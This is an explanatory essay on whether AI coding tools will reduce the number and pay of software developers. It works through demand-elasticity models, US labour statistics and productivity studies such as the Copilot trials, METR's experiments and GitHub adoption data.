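# Would AI Productivity Gains Reduce the Number and Pay of Software Developers?

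## The argument and the terms it uses

Software developers design and build computer programs. They held about 1.7 million US jobs in 2024, at a median wage of $133,080 a year compared with $49,500 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, an entry in the US government's handbook of occupations. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, many developers have worked with large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can write code on request. Few occupations have taken up the technology so heavily. *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve Board study by Crane and Soto (2026), notes that computer and mathematical jobs make up 3.4% of the American workforce but accounted for more than a third of queries to Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, in data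 from early 2025, and that nearly all of those queries were about programming.

Much of the public worry is that AI will replace developers. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026), a report from Boston University, describes a steady run of predictions that AI will soon cause mass layoffs of developers, and a fear that other office work will follow. A more modest argument holds that even if people still produced every program, speeding up their work by about a quarter would be enough to reduce the number of developers and their pay.

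### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. AI raises software output per developer by about 25%.
2. The amount of software that people want does not rise to match.
3. So employers need fewer developers.
4. The number of people trained for the work adjusts slowly, so supply exceeds demand.
5. So pay falls, as it did in the skilled manufacturing trades that automation and offshoring shrank. (Offshoring means moving work, or buying its product, from a lower-wage country.)

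Premise 3 is arithmetic. If each developer produces a quarter more and employers want only as much software as before, eight developers can do the work of ten. Anyone who disputes that result has to deny premise 1 or premise 2.

Those two are empirical, and the 25% is only a round figure for working through the argument. "Output" is also ambiguous. It can mean code written, tasks finished or software released, and a gain in code written may lead to a smaller gain in software released, since somebody still has to check the code and decide what is worth building. Premise 4 is also empirical, but it depends on facts about students and career-changers that have little to do with AI. Premise 5 combines ordinary economics, in which a surplus of workers pushes pay down, with an analogy to toolmakers and machinists.

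The analogy is the loosest part of the argument. *Will AI take away the coding jobs?*, from the economics newsletter Noahpinion, uses the same history, the spread of machine tools, to explain why AI might *increase* the number of coding jobs. *Four futures for cognitive labor*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects several such precedents, including the trade in natural ice. Artificial ice plants and then home refrigerators destroyed that trade, and making refrigerators never employed as many people as cutting and shipping ice had. The essay uses its cases to raise two questions: whether the technology is a tool for workers or a substitute for them, and whether demand for the product grows enough to increase the amount of labour that goes into it. The five-premise argument assumes that AI is a tool and depends almost entirely on the answer to the second question.

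People often skip that second question. The consultancy IDC (2026) describes a chief information officer whose staff could now build an application in about a sixth of the time it used to take. The company's chief executive concluded that five-sixths of the software engineers could go. That follows only if the company wants the same number of applications as before, and IDC does not mention anyone checking whether it did. IDC advised putting the freed time to use.

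### The argument among programmers

Programmers were debating this soon after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in 2023. In one online discussion about how far language models should lower a programmer's salary and career expectations, a working programmer who already used the models heavily took the pessimistic view that faster programmers finish more tasks in less time, so the shortage of programmers eases and earnings stagnate or fall. The programmer stated premise 1 and something close to premises 3 and 5, but left premise 2 unstated.

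The replies addressed the missing step. One person answered that someone would still have to design and install the tools for automating everybody else's work, so there was plenty of software left to write. Another mostly agreed with the pessimist but thought the transition would depend on how much pent-up demand there was for programming. A third said that programming had already become far easier since punch cards without hurting the career or its pay.

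Two other participants made opposite forecasts about much the same technology. One expected that if an AI could coach people through the work like a senior engineer, companies would hire three times as many engineers at a third of the pay. The other expected companies to need a third as many engineers for a given quantity of software and to pay each three times as much. Neither offered evidence, but their forecasts show that headcount and pay can move in opposite directions, so a finding about one is not enough to determine the other.

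The pessimistic programmer also expected that models would be able to replace junior developers outright within one to three years, and most programmers some years later. This prediction is separate from the argument about productivity gains, because the size of the gain per developer hardly matters if AI can do the whole job.

A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Will programmer compensation decouple from productivity*, makes the case about pay from personal experience. The programmer who wrote it estimated that they were shipping code two to three times as fast with AI help, for about the same salary. The post argues that AI coding tools let more people write more code, which increases the supply of programming and so lowers the market wage. This explanation mixes two effects. More code from each worker is premise 1, and it lowers pay only if employers run short of uses for the code. More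 people able to do the work is an increase in the supply of labour, which can lower pay even if demand for software is booming.

One reply to the post describes another way pay could fall, even if nobody new enters the field. Each company has a limited amount of valuable programming work, at least in the short run. Faster programmers finish it sooner, so the last hour of work an employer buys is spent on something less valuable. In a competitive market, the value of that last hour sets the wage, so pay can drop even as every programmer produces more. A comment that Willison (2024) posted on a blog about AI raises the concern of de-skilling, in which companies come to treat programming as an unskilled trade and pay accordingly. All of these routes lead to the same outcome as premise 5, but they would show up differently in the data, and only some require a surplus of trained people first.

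### Demand, supply, elasticity and surplus

*Labour demand* is the number of developers employers want at each level of pay. A household's demand for cleaning, for example, might be a weekly visit at $20 an hour and a monthly one at $40. AI can raise or lower the number of developers wanted at any given level of pay, because a faster developer is worth more to an employer with work waiting, while an employer without it needs less of that developer's time. Ewers, writing from inside the industry in January 2025, made the hopeful case that greater efficiency would lead businesses to take on more projects. They leave many useful software projects undone because the return would not cover the cost, and more efficient development raises the return on each project, making some of them worth doing.

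*Labour supply* is the number of people willing to do a job at each level of pay. For example, few babysitters will work on New Year's Eve at the usual rate, but more will for double. An article on the economics website Econlib, which touches on technical workers, says that as a general rule people supply more labour at higher wages, "although perhaps not much more", and firms want less of it.

Labour supply responds to expectations as well as to pay. In *Would you pursue software engineering as a career today*, a 2023 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a former copywriter in mid-career asked whether to retrain. The copywriter then took introductory courses in four computer languages, but decided against it within months, after watching technology companies lay people off and graduates of short coding courses struggle to find work. The copywriter had committed very little, however. Developers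 usually need a bachelor's degree, and a student three years into one has much less room to change course. Premise 4 relies on this sort of delay.

*Elasticity* measures how strongly one quantity responds to another. Halving air fares would fill many more seats, whereas few people would put more salt on their food if its price halved. The price elasticity of demand for software is the percentage rise in the amount bought when the price falls by 1%. If purchases rise by 2%, the elasticity is 2, and economists call demand elastic because the figure is above 1. If purchases rise by only 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5 and demand is inelastic. Similarly, the elasticity of labour supply is the percentage change in the number of people offering to work as developers when their pay changes by 1%.

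Premise 2 amounts to the claim that demand for software is inelastic. Crane and Soto say that if it is, fewer coders can meet it and employment may fall, but if demand is elastic, more efficient coders serve a much larger market and employment may rise. They think the second effect is more likely in the long run than the short run, since businesses need time to adapt and develop new products, but they say theory alone is not enough to determine which case holds. Bessen is more definite, arguing that AI lowers the price of software, improves its quality and makes new products possible. Bessen says the number of developers has risen because demand has grown faster than output per developer for decades, but allows that this could stop, as it eventually did in textiles.

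*Excess supply* of developers means that more people want developer jobs at current pay than employers want to hire. For example, Econlib quotes a systems analyst in an earlier slump who kept meeting people who had been out of work for a year or more.

The words "at current pay" matter in that definition because the surplus would disappear if pay dropped at once. Some people would leave the field, and employers would find it worthwhile to hire others. A surplus lasts only if pay or the number of trained people adjusts slowly.

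### Developers, programmers and coders

Most of the statistics in this debate are American, and they divide the people who make software into two occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that software developers analyse what users need, design the software and plan how its pieces will fit together. Computer programmers turn those designs into instructions that a computer can follow, according to the bureau's *Computer Programmers*. The division comes from organising the work so that one person draws up the plan and another writes the code. But the bureau says that some developers write code themselves and that the two jobs overlap in some businesses.

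Programmers held 121,200 jobs in 2024, about one for every fourteen developer jobs, at a median wage of $98,670. The bureau projects that the number of programmers will fall by 6% between 2024 and 2034, while the number of developers will rise by 16%. So a headline about the decline of "programming jobs" may be about programmers only.

Part of that decline may also reflect work being counted under other occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives automation, including AI, as one reason for the projected fall, and adds that some of the more skilled programming tasks will probably move to other workers, such as developers. Official classification rules also require the Bureau and other agencies to classify people by the work they perform, and to put anyone who fits two occupations into the one that requires more skill. Someone who used to write code from other people's designs and now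 designs as well would probably be reclassified from programmer to developer without changing jobs.

Researchers who want to study everyone who writes code therefore choose for themselves which occupations to count. Crane and Soto used O\*NET, a government-sponsored database that rates the importance of computer programming in most occupations on a scale from 1 to 5, and classed occupations above a cut-off of 2.76 as "coders". The group includes developers, programmers, database administrators, web developers, some physical scientists and the people who program computer-controlled machine tools. It made up about 3.7% of American employment in 2022. The cut-off narrowly excludes computing managers, who score 2.75.

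O\*NET has no programming score for software developers, and its list of their tasks suggests that they write little code. Crane and Soto thought this was wrong, found support in workers' own descriptions of their duties, and included developers anyway. This choice matters because developers are the largest single group on the list. It is also hard to reconcile with the bureau's statement that writing code is not a developer's primary responsibility.

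Commercial data add to the confusion. The labour-market data firm Lightcast has a category called *Computer programmers* that merges four official occupations, including two kinds of software developer. The most common job title in it is "software engineer".

Counts of software developers can differ widely even when they use the same term. Bessen counts 2.5 million in February 2026, while the bureau counts 1.69 million for 2024. Growth can't explain the gap, because Bessen puts the increase since ChatGPT's release at a little over 400,000, which implies roughly 2.1 million developers in late 2022, already well above the bureau's later figure. The two counts must use different sources or definitions. Comparisons over time are therefore of little use unless both figures come from the same series, since setting the bureau's 2024 figure against Bessen's 2026 figure would wrongly suggest a boom.

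### Fewer than today, or fewer than otherwise

"Fewer developers" can mean fewer than there are now, or fewer than there would have been without AI. The first can be checked by counting, but the second needs a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened without the change in question, because nobody can observe that directly.

If an occupation of 1,000 people has been growing by 5% a year and continues at that rate, it will have about 1,158 people after three more years. If growth slows to 2%, it will have about 1,061. Employment still rises, but there are about 97 fewer jobs than there would have been at the old rate.

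Something like this may be happening. Crane and Soto find that the number of coders has kept rising since ChatGPT appeared, but that its annual growth is about 3 percentage points lower than before. To reach that figure, they had to separate AI from ordinary business troubles, so they estimated how many coders there would be if coders had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce as the industries grew and shrank. If banks cut a tenth of all their staff, for instance, Crane and Soto would expect them to cut a tenth of their coders too, and would attribute none of that loss to AI. The remaining slowdown is specific to the occupation, though AI need not have caused all of it. The method also leaves out any extra demand for labour that AI creates across the whole economy. Since employment can keep rising while its growth slows, Bessen's report of record employment and Crane and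 Soto's finding of a marked slowdown can both be right.

The same ambiguity affects pay and premise 3. A salary that stays flat is lower than it would have been if it would otherwise have risen. Strictly read, premise 3 compares the number of developers needed with AI to the number the same software would have required without it, so a rise in the total number of developers does not refute it.

The rest of the argument does not need an absolute fall in the number of jobs either. In the example above, suppose that colleges had expected growth of 5% to continue and had trained people for it. After three years there would be about 1,158 developers for 1,061 jobs. Some of the other 97 might find good work in neighbouring occupations, a possibility Crane and Soto raise, and the pressure on pay would then be slight. If they could not, there would be the surplus described in premise 4, even though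 the number of developer jobs had grown every year.

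## How a 25% productivity gain translates into headcount

If companies want only as much software as before, a 25% gain lets 80 developers do the work of 100 (100/1.25 = 80), so headcount falls by 20%. A 25% cut would leave 75 developers, who could do only 94% of the old work even at the higher productivity. In general, if output per developer rises by a factor of A, the headcount needed for a fixed amount of software falls to 1/A of its old level.

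Time savings must be converted into productivity gains before they can be used to estimate headcount. A developer who needs 25% less time for each task finishes 1/0.75 = 1.33 times as many tasks in the same period, a gain of 33%. The gap between the two percentages grows as the time saved increases. Brookings' *How AI-powered software development may affect labor markets* describes an early trial in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a task in 55.8% less time, or about 2.3 times as fast.

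The output in A also has to be software that someone can use or sell, so releases are a better guide than commits (saved batches of code changes). Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate that AI tools raised developers' commits by 180% but their software releases by only 30%. With demand fixed, a 180% gain would imply a 64% cut in headcount, while a 30% gain would imply a 23% cut.

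### When cheaper software sells more

Fixed demand is an extreme case. If developers produce more for the same pay, software costs less to make, and buyers may want more of it. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, gives a simple model of this. Let L be the number of developers, w their pay, p the price of a unit of software and e the price elasticity of demand.

1. Developers produce A × L units of software.
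2. If pay is the only cost, a unit costs w/A to make. Competition between sellers pushes the price down to that cost, so p = w/A. With pay fixed, a 25% gain lowers the price by 20%.
3. Buyers want k × p^(−e) units, where k stands for the size of the market. (Bessen leaves the shape of demand open at this stage. A constant elasticity is the easiest to work with.)
4. Employers hire enough developers to produce what buyers want, so A × L = k × (w/A)^(−e). Dividing both sides by A gives L = k × w^(−e) × A^(e−1).

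Since k and w stay the same, headcount changes by a factor of A^(e−1). The e is there because buyers want more software at the lower price, and the −1 because each unit requires fewer developers.

Take an elasticity of 2. The price falls to 0.8 of its old level, purchases rise to 0.8^(−2) = 1.56 times their old level, and producing that much takes 156/1.25 = 125 developers. Purchases rise by 56% rather than 40% because the 2% response to each 1% price cut compounds. Here are the results for other elasticities, and for developers who become two or five times as productive:

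| Price elasticity of demand (e) | A = 1.25 | A = 2 | A = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20% | −50% | −80% |
| 0.5 | −10.6% | −29.3% | −55.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +11.8% | +41.4% | +123.6% |
| 2 | +25% | +100% | +400% |

If pay is the only cost, all the money that buyers spend on software goes to developers, so at fixed pay the number of developers is proportional to total spending. At an elasticity of 1, software gets 20% cheaper and buyers take 25% more of it, so total spending and headcount stay the same, which explains the row of zeros. Premise 2 of the pessimistic argument, that demand doesn't rise to match, therefore amounts to a prediction that total spending on software will fall.

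A larger productivity gain magnifies the effect on headcount without changing its direction, as long as the elasticity stays constant. That assumption is less plausible for a fivefold gain than for a 25% one. Bessen argues that elasticity tends to decline as a product gets cheaper, because buyers have already met their more valuable needs. Suppose that e is 1.5 while productivity doubles and 0.5 while it rises from double to fivefold. Headcount first grows by 41%, then shrinks until it is 11% below where it started. Early growth in developer jobs would therefore not rule out a later decline.

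### Costs other than developers' pay

Software companies also pay for computers, cloud services, offices and sales staff. Cheaper development does not directly lower those bills, so the price of software falls by a smaller percentage than the cost of developing it.

Angrist (2024), in *Labor Demand*, a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the standard formula for how employers respond to a change in the price of labour. Let s be labour's share of total cost. Let σ (sigma) measure how readily employers substitute between labour and other inputs: if labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other inputs, employers use σ% more labour relative to them. When the price of labour falls by 1%, the amount of labour employers want rises by

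s·e + (1 − s)·σ percent.

The first term reflects the s·e% rise in sales when the product gets s% cheaper. The second reflects employers using more labour in place of other inputs.

At fixed pay, a 1% productivity gain lowers the cost of a given amount of work by about 1%. Employers then want s·e + (1 − s)·σ percent more work, where s is developers' share of production costs, e is the price elasticity of demand for the product, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between developers and other inputs. Existing developers already supply 1% more work, so headcount rises only if s·e + (1 − s)·σ exceeds 1.

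Headcount can fall even when demand is elastic. Suppose labour is 70% of cost, the price elasticity of demand is 1.2 and the elasticity of substitution between labour and other inputs (σ) is 0.3. The sum is then 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.93, which is 0.07 short of 1. Multiplying that shortfall by 0.223, the natural logarithm of 1.25, gives a fall in headcount of about 1.6%. The condition is exact only for small changes. Over a full 25% gain, labour's share of cost falls from 70% to 67%, and headcount falls by 1.9%. With the same labour share and σ, the price elasticity of demand must be at least 1.3 to keep headcount from falling, or 1.7 if labour is only half of cost.

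A low σ seems reasonable for software. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output at one stage of the work and the human effort that follows, such as reviewing the code. Their elasticity isn't quite the same as σ, which here also covers offices and servers, but it suggests that adding much more of one input does little to replace the other.

AI tools add a cost of their own, which was small until recently. In *How are engineering leaders approaching 2026 AI tooling budgets?*, DX surveyed 50 people who control engineering budgets and found that nearly half had set aside 1–3% for AI tools. Some companies now spend much more. According to Jellyfish's *How to Measure the True Cost of AI Coding Tools per Developer*, the research firm Gartner found that about 6% of technology leaders spend over $2,000 per developer each month. That is at least $24,000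 a year, or 18% of the median American developer's wage.

Bills of that size can turn a rise in headcount into a fall. If pay and AI are the only costs, a 25% productivity gain that adds 18% to the cost of each developer lowers the cost of software to 1.18/1.25 = 0.944 of its old level, so the price falls by less than 6%. At an elasticity of 1.5, headcount then drops by about 13%, instead of rising by 12% as in the table. The employer still saves money, but the price falls too little for buyers to purchase much more software. If AI cost a quarter of a developer's pay, the cost of software would not fall at all.

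Gartner (2026) predicts that AI coding costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. If that means the cost per developer, output per developer would have to more than double for software to become cheaper to make. It would not make sense for an employer to pay that much for a 25% gain, so the forecast is plausible only if productivity gains are much larger.

### How long growth takes to absorb the gain

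Demand for software may also grow for reasons unrelated to productivity or price, as the economy expands or more businesses move online. Suppose this adds 5% a year to the amount of software buyers want, and they don't respond to price. A one-off 25% productivity gain cuts headcount from 100 to 80. Headcount returns to 100 once demand has risen by 25%, which takes ln(1.25)/ln(1.05), or about 4.6 years. With growth of 2% a year, it takes more than 11 years.

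If buyers do respond to price, with an elasticity of 0.5, the initial drop in headcount is smaller and 5% annual growth in demand reverses it in about 2.3 years. If they don't, the same growth takes 14 years to absorb a doubling of productivity and 33 years to absorb a fivefold gain.

After 4.6 years, headcount has only returned to its old level of 100. Without the productivity gain it would have reached 125, so there are still 20% fewer developers as a result of the gain.

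If the same 25% gain is spread over five years, productivity grows about 4.6% a year, slightly less than demand. Headcount therefore rises steadily from 100 to 102, and employers can adjust by hiring a little more slowly. If the gain is sudden, a fifth of developers have nothing to do at first, so headcount drops to 80 before reaching the same 102 after five years.

Bessen's 2026 report argues that since software has absorbed large gains before, a 50% improvement should add jobs too. Most of those gains came slowly, though. Bessen's figures have US output per developer rising by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022, a pace at which a 25% gain takes nearly six years. It then rose by 6.0% a year until 2025, which shortens the time to just under four. Software output grew by about 9.3% a year, enough for headcount to increase by some 3% a year even at the faster pace. (That 9.3% includes any software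 people bought because it was getting cheaper, so it isn't comparable with the 5% above.)

If a 50% gain came all at once on top of the old 3.9% trend, and the extra price cut attracted no extra buyers, headcount would take about eight years to recover. Bessen's history is good evidence that developers can become much more productive over decades without losing jobs, but it is weaker evidence about two or three years of rapid change.

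Buyers may also delay projects if they expect software to keep getting cheaper. The software engineer Kent Beck observes that falling costs are a reason to write programs later, though he suspects that people will often try something now anyway when trying costs almost nothing. If buyers do wait, demand will respond to lower prices only after productivity has risen, and headcount will dip in the meantime.

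### Who gets the savings

Buyers can respond only to savings that reach them. *Has Technology Hurt Less Skilled Workers?* (Chennells and Van Reenen, 1999), a survey of research on technology and jobs, points out that a company with market power may keep part of a cost reduction as profit. Workers may also take part of it as higher pay or lighter work. Either way, the price falls by less and sales grow by less. A 25% productivity gain cuts costs by 20%. With an elasticity of 1.5, headcount rises 12% if the price also falls by 20%, but drops 6% if the price falls by only 10%. Market power doesn't always limit the price cut. A seller who always charges 40% above cost will cut the price by 20% when cost falls by 20%.

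American price data offer a rough check. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025), puts business investment in packaged software at $334.6 billion in 2024. Its *Real Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025) gives the same series in 2017 prices. Dividing the first series by the second gives an implied price, which fell by nearly 3% in both 2021 and 2022, was flat in 2023 and rose by 2.3% in 2024. The implied price of custom software, calculated the same way from the bureau's figures, barely moved between 2022 and 2024.

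So software prices had not fallen 20% by 2024. That doesn't settle much, because other prices were rising, so software still became somewhat cheaper by comparison, and because the newer coding agents had yet to spread. More recent list prices don't suggest a large cut either. Licenseware's *Software Price Increases 2025* lists increases of 5% to 43% for Microsoft 365 at renewals from July 2026 and of 17% to 22% for Google Workspace in 2025, along with a few reductions elsewhere. But a list price may cover new features as well as old ones, so it is a poor measure of what a given amount of software costs.

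The formula also fits packaged software badly. Another copy costs almost nothing to produce, so the price needn't follow the cost of writing the software. If its developers work faster, a company may charge the same and add features, or start a second product. Demand for developers then depends on how many more features and products are worth building at the lower cost.

Prices should follow costs more closely in contract work, where clients can ask for competing bids. Crane and Soto find that about 40% of American coders work in computer systems design and related services, which includes much of this contracting. Some companies also write software for themselves, which accounted for $97.4 billion in 2024, or 14% of American business investment in software, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. These companies are both producer and buyer, so they get the whole saving without any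 change in a market price.

Evidence from single companies can mislead, because a company that adopts AI before its rivals can undercut them, take their customers, and may hire even if total software purchases don't rise. Chennells and Van Reenen cite a French study in which new production processes strongly raised employment at the firms that introduced them but had no such effect across whole industries.

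### Developers who differ, and AI that works alone

The formula also treats developers as interchangeable. The original 100 might consist of 30 juniors, who mostly write code, and 70 seniors. If AI cuts the work to what 80 people can do but saves only junior labour, the number of juniors falls from 30 to 10, a loss of two-thirds, while the number of seniors stays at 70.

In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied the coding assistant GitHub Copilot at 5,414 multinational companies. Among companies that adopted it earlier because a contract review happened to fall due, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced engineers didn't change. An average for the whole occupation would hide most of the drop in junior hiring.

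The last assumption is that AI remains a tool, so that no software gets made without developers. If employers can buy AI's work in place of a developer's, AI counts as one of the other inputs, and a different formula from Angrist applies. When the other inputs get 1% cheaper, demand for labour changes by (1 − s)(e − σ) percent, so jobs increase only if e, the price elasticity of demand, is greater than σ.

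Suppose AI accounts for all non-labour costs, which are 30% of the total, and the price of AI falls by 10%. With an elasticity of 1.2 and a σ of 0.3, employers want about 2.7% more labour. If AI is a close substitute for developers, with a σ of 3, employers want about 5.4% less labour.

Easy substitution therefore helps developers when AI makes their own work cheaper, since employers then use more of that work in place of other inputs, but it hurts them when AI itself gets cheaper. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) addresses the second case, predicting that an occupation will grow only if demand is elastic and technology is a poor substitute for its workers. Its example of easy substitution is a σ of 5, and the price elasticity would have to be above 5 to protect jobs.

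*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for jobs. At a price elasticity of 1.5, well above 1, human unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, more because of reduced hiring than layoffs. AI ended up doing about a third of the work at an elasticity of 4 as well, but unemployment rose by only 0.7 points because companies grew fast enough to put AI into new positions.

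## How much AI raises developers' output

Trials in real companies give some support to the estimate that AI raises developers' output by about 25%. Other results range from tasks that took 19% longer with AI to a 17-fold rise in lines of code. The studies involved different tools and developers, but much of the variation comes from differences in what the researchers measured.

### Early trials of Copilot

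The trial with the 55.8% time saving tested GitHub Copilot on one small job. According to Brookings, Peng and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 professional programmers through a freelancing site and asked each to write a basic web server. At the time, Copilot only suggested code as the programmer typed. It did not significantly affect whether participants succeeded. Less experienced programmers sped up more than others.

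A short program written from scratch is close to the best case for such a tool, since the programmer has no old code to fit in with and no colleague to consult. Other early experiments that Brookings describes gave lower figures. Vaithilingam and colleagues had participants do one task with Copilot and another without it, and found no significant difference in speed, though participants liked using it. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 made programmers 27% faster at writing code for web pages. Mozannar and colleagues watched 21 programmers work and found that they spent nearly half their time dealing with Copilot, including checking and editing its suggestions.

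Cui and colleagues then ran randomised trials on developers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers with AI in these trials completed tasks at a 26% faster rate but made only 13.6% more commits, about half the gain. The 26% figure is the most direct support for "about a quarter", and it measures tasks completed with an early autocomplete tool.

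Daniotti and colleagues also cite two studies that used the gradual roll-out of Copilot as a natural experiment. Access to Copilot raised commits by 5.5% in one study and accepted code changes by about 6% in the other. Both figures are averages over everyone with access, including people who seldom used it.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, got the opposite result in 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and on those they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and two of Anthropic's Claude models.

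In a trial reported by METR (2026), developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. At that rate, they would finish 16% fewer tasks per hour. Yet they believed AI had made them 20% faster, according to a blog post by Dubach (2026). The trial covered only a few people who already knew their code very well, so it is weak evidence about developers in general, though it is better evidence that developers' own estimates of the time they save are unreliable.

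METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, equivalent to 22% and 4% more tasks per hour. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR doesn't trust these numbers, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

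METR concludes that the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but does not say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, supports the view that these estimates are too low. It finds an estimated speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers withheld mostly tasks of that kind, the trial missed some of the largest gains.

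### Following developers who adopt AI

It is getting harder to find developers willing to give up AI, so an attractive alternative is to study what happens when they start using it. Demirer and colleagues did this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They combined GitHub's public records with confidential Microsoft data on Copilot use.

They ran a matched event study, which paired each developer who adopted a tool with another who had been similarly active over the corresponding 12 weeks a year earlier. They then compared how the output of the two changed, from 11 weeks before the adoption date to 30 weeks after it. Drawing matches from the previous year kept undetected AI users out of the comparison group. Because developers tend to try new tools when they are busy, each match also had to have submitted code for review on the corresponding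 date a year earlier.

The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete, the original form of Copilot, suggests code while the developer types. Interactive agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take on a whole task and return the code for review. Here are the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
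|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Interactive agents | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Autonomous agents | 658% | 34% | 72% | 14% | not estimated |

(A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for others to review.)

Adding the effects gives the totals mentioned earlier, a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases. Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete alone and 140% with autocomplete and interactive agents. Projects rise by about 50% with all three tools. The estimates come from different groups of developers, so the totals don't describe one group that moved from no AI to all three tools. The 30% for releases includes no effect from autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves.

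Busy developers might have produced more even without AI. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products that don't use AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. After developers started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, commits rose by about 23% and stayed higher, though Docker may have caused some of that rise. A bias of 23 points would account for much of the 36% gain from autocomplete, but most of the 109% gain from interactive agents would remain. GitHub Pro is probably the fairer comparison for autocomplete, since the researchers identified the users of both from subscriptions in 2022.

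The study's averaging method is a bigger problem for the headcount question. It gives each developer's percentage gain equal weight, so someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as someone who goes from 20 to 60. Employers need to know how much total output rises, and the most active developers produce most of that output. The least active quarter of developers increased their commits by 217% with interactive agents, and the most active quarter by 62%. Adding up the three tools' effects for the most active quarter gives about 90%, half the headline figure.

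The release figure is also less reliable than the commit figure. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, a minority of the sample. The gain was 29% for users of Claude Code but close to zero for users of Copilot's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex. This may be because Claude Code's users were more skilled. If the estimates for autocomplete and interactive agents are independent, the margin of error on the combined 30% is about plus or minus ten percentage points.

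Releasing more software does not necessarily mean that people use more of it. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before agents spread to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or they may be competing for a limited amount of attention, and the data don't show which.

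Daniotti and colleagues estimated a far smaller gain with a different method. They trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on 80 million commits to Python projects. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30% of the new functions (self-contained blocks of code) that American contributors submitted. They compared each developer's output at different levels of AI use and estimated that this much use raised commits by 2.4%.

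Daniotti and colleagues' data end before interactive agents spread, so their 2.4% should be compared with the 36% for autocomplete, which is still 15 times as large. Part of the gap arises because the 2.4% is for an average level of use, and because the program that detects AI code sometimes mistakes human code for AI code, which lowers the estimate. The researchers call their figure conservative, but also say their design is not ideal for identifying cause and effect. Given the company trials, the true effect of autocomplete on commits is probably between 2.4% and 36%.

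### Why more code leads to few extra releases

Developers also have to work out what users need, review each other's code, test it and fix what breaks. Speeding up one part saves time only on that part, so the slower parts limit how much software gets finished. Economists call this the weak-link problem.

Suppose a piece of software takes 100 hours, of which 30 go on writing code. (Dubach puts coding at 25% to 35% of the development process.) If AI doubles the speed of coding, the total falls to 15 + 70 = 85 hours, and developers can produce 100/85 = 1.18 times as much software. Here are the results for other speeds:

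| Coding speed | Total hours | Gain in finished software |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 94 | 6% |
| 2 times | 85 | 18% |
| 3 times | 80 | 25% |
| 10 times | 73 | 37% |
| Instant | 70 | 43% |

So developers have to write code three times as fast to finish 25% more software. If AI helps only with coding, the gain cannot exceed 43%. It can also be smaller than the table shows, because AI-written code needs checking. If coding takes 15 hours instead of 30 but the other work grows from 70 hours to 85, the total is still 100 hours.

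The example assumes that developers spend the time they save on the other stages of further projects. Demirer and colleagues use a stricter model in which the human effort at each later stage stays fixed. Software passes through six stages, from lines of code to files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. If the output of one stage rises by a factor of A, the output of the next rises by a factor of

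[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

θ (theta) measures how much a stage depends on the input it receives from the previous one, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that input and the effort of the people working on it. If σ were zero, the two would have to rise together, like cars and drivers. Demirer and colleagues chose the values that best fitted the autocomplete results, a θ of 0.75 and the σ of 0.25 mentioned earlier. That makes ρ equal to −3.

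With those values, doubling the output of one stage raises the output of the next by 43%. Even an unlimited supply from one stage raises the next stage's output by only 59%, and after all five steps, releases rise by about 9%. Autocomplete roughly tripled the lines of code developers produced, and the model predicts that this also raises releases by about 9%. So in the model, autocomplete had already delivered almost all the extra releases that faster code-writing alone could bring.

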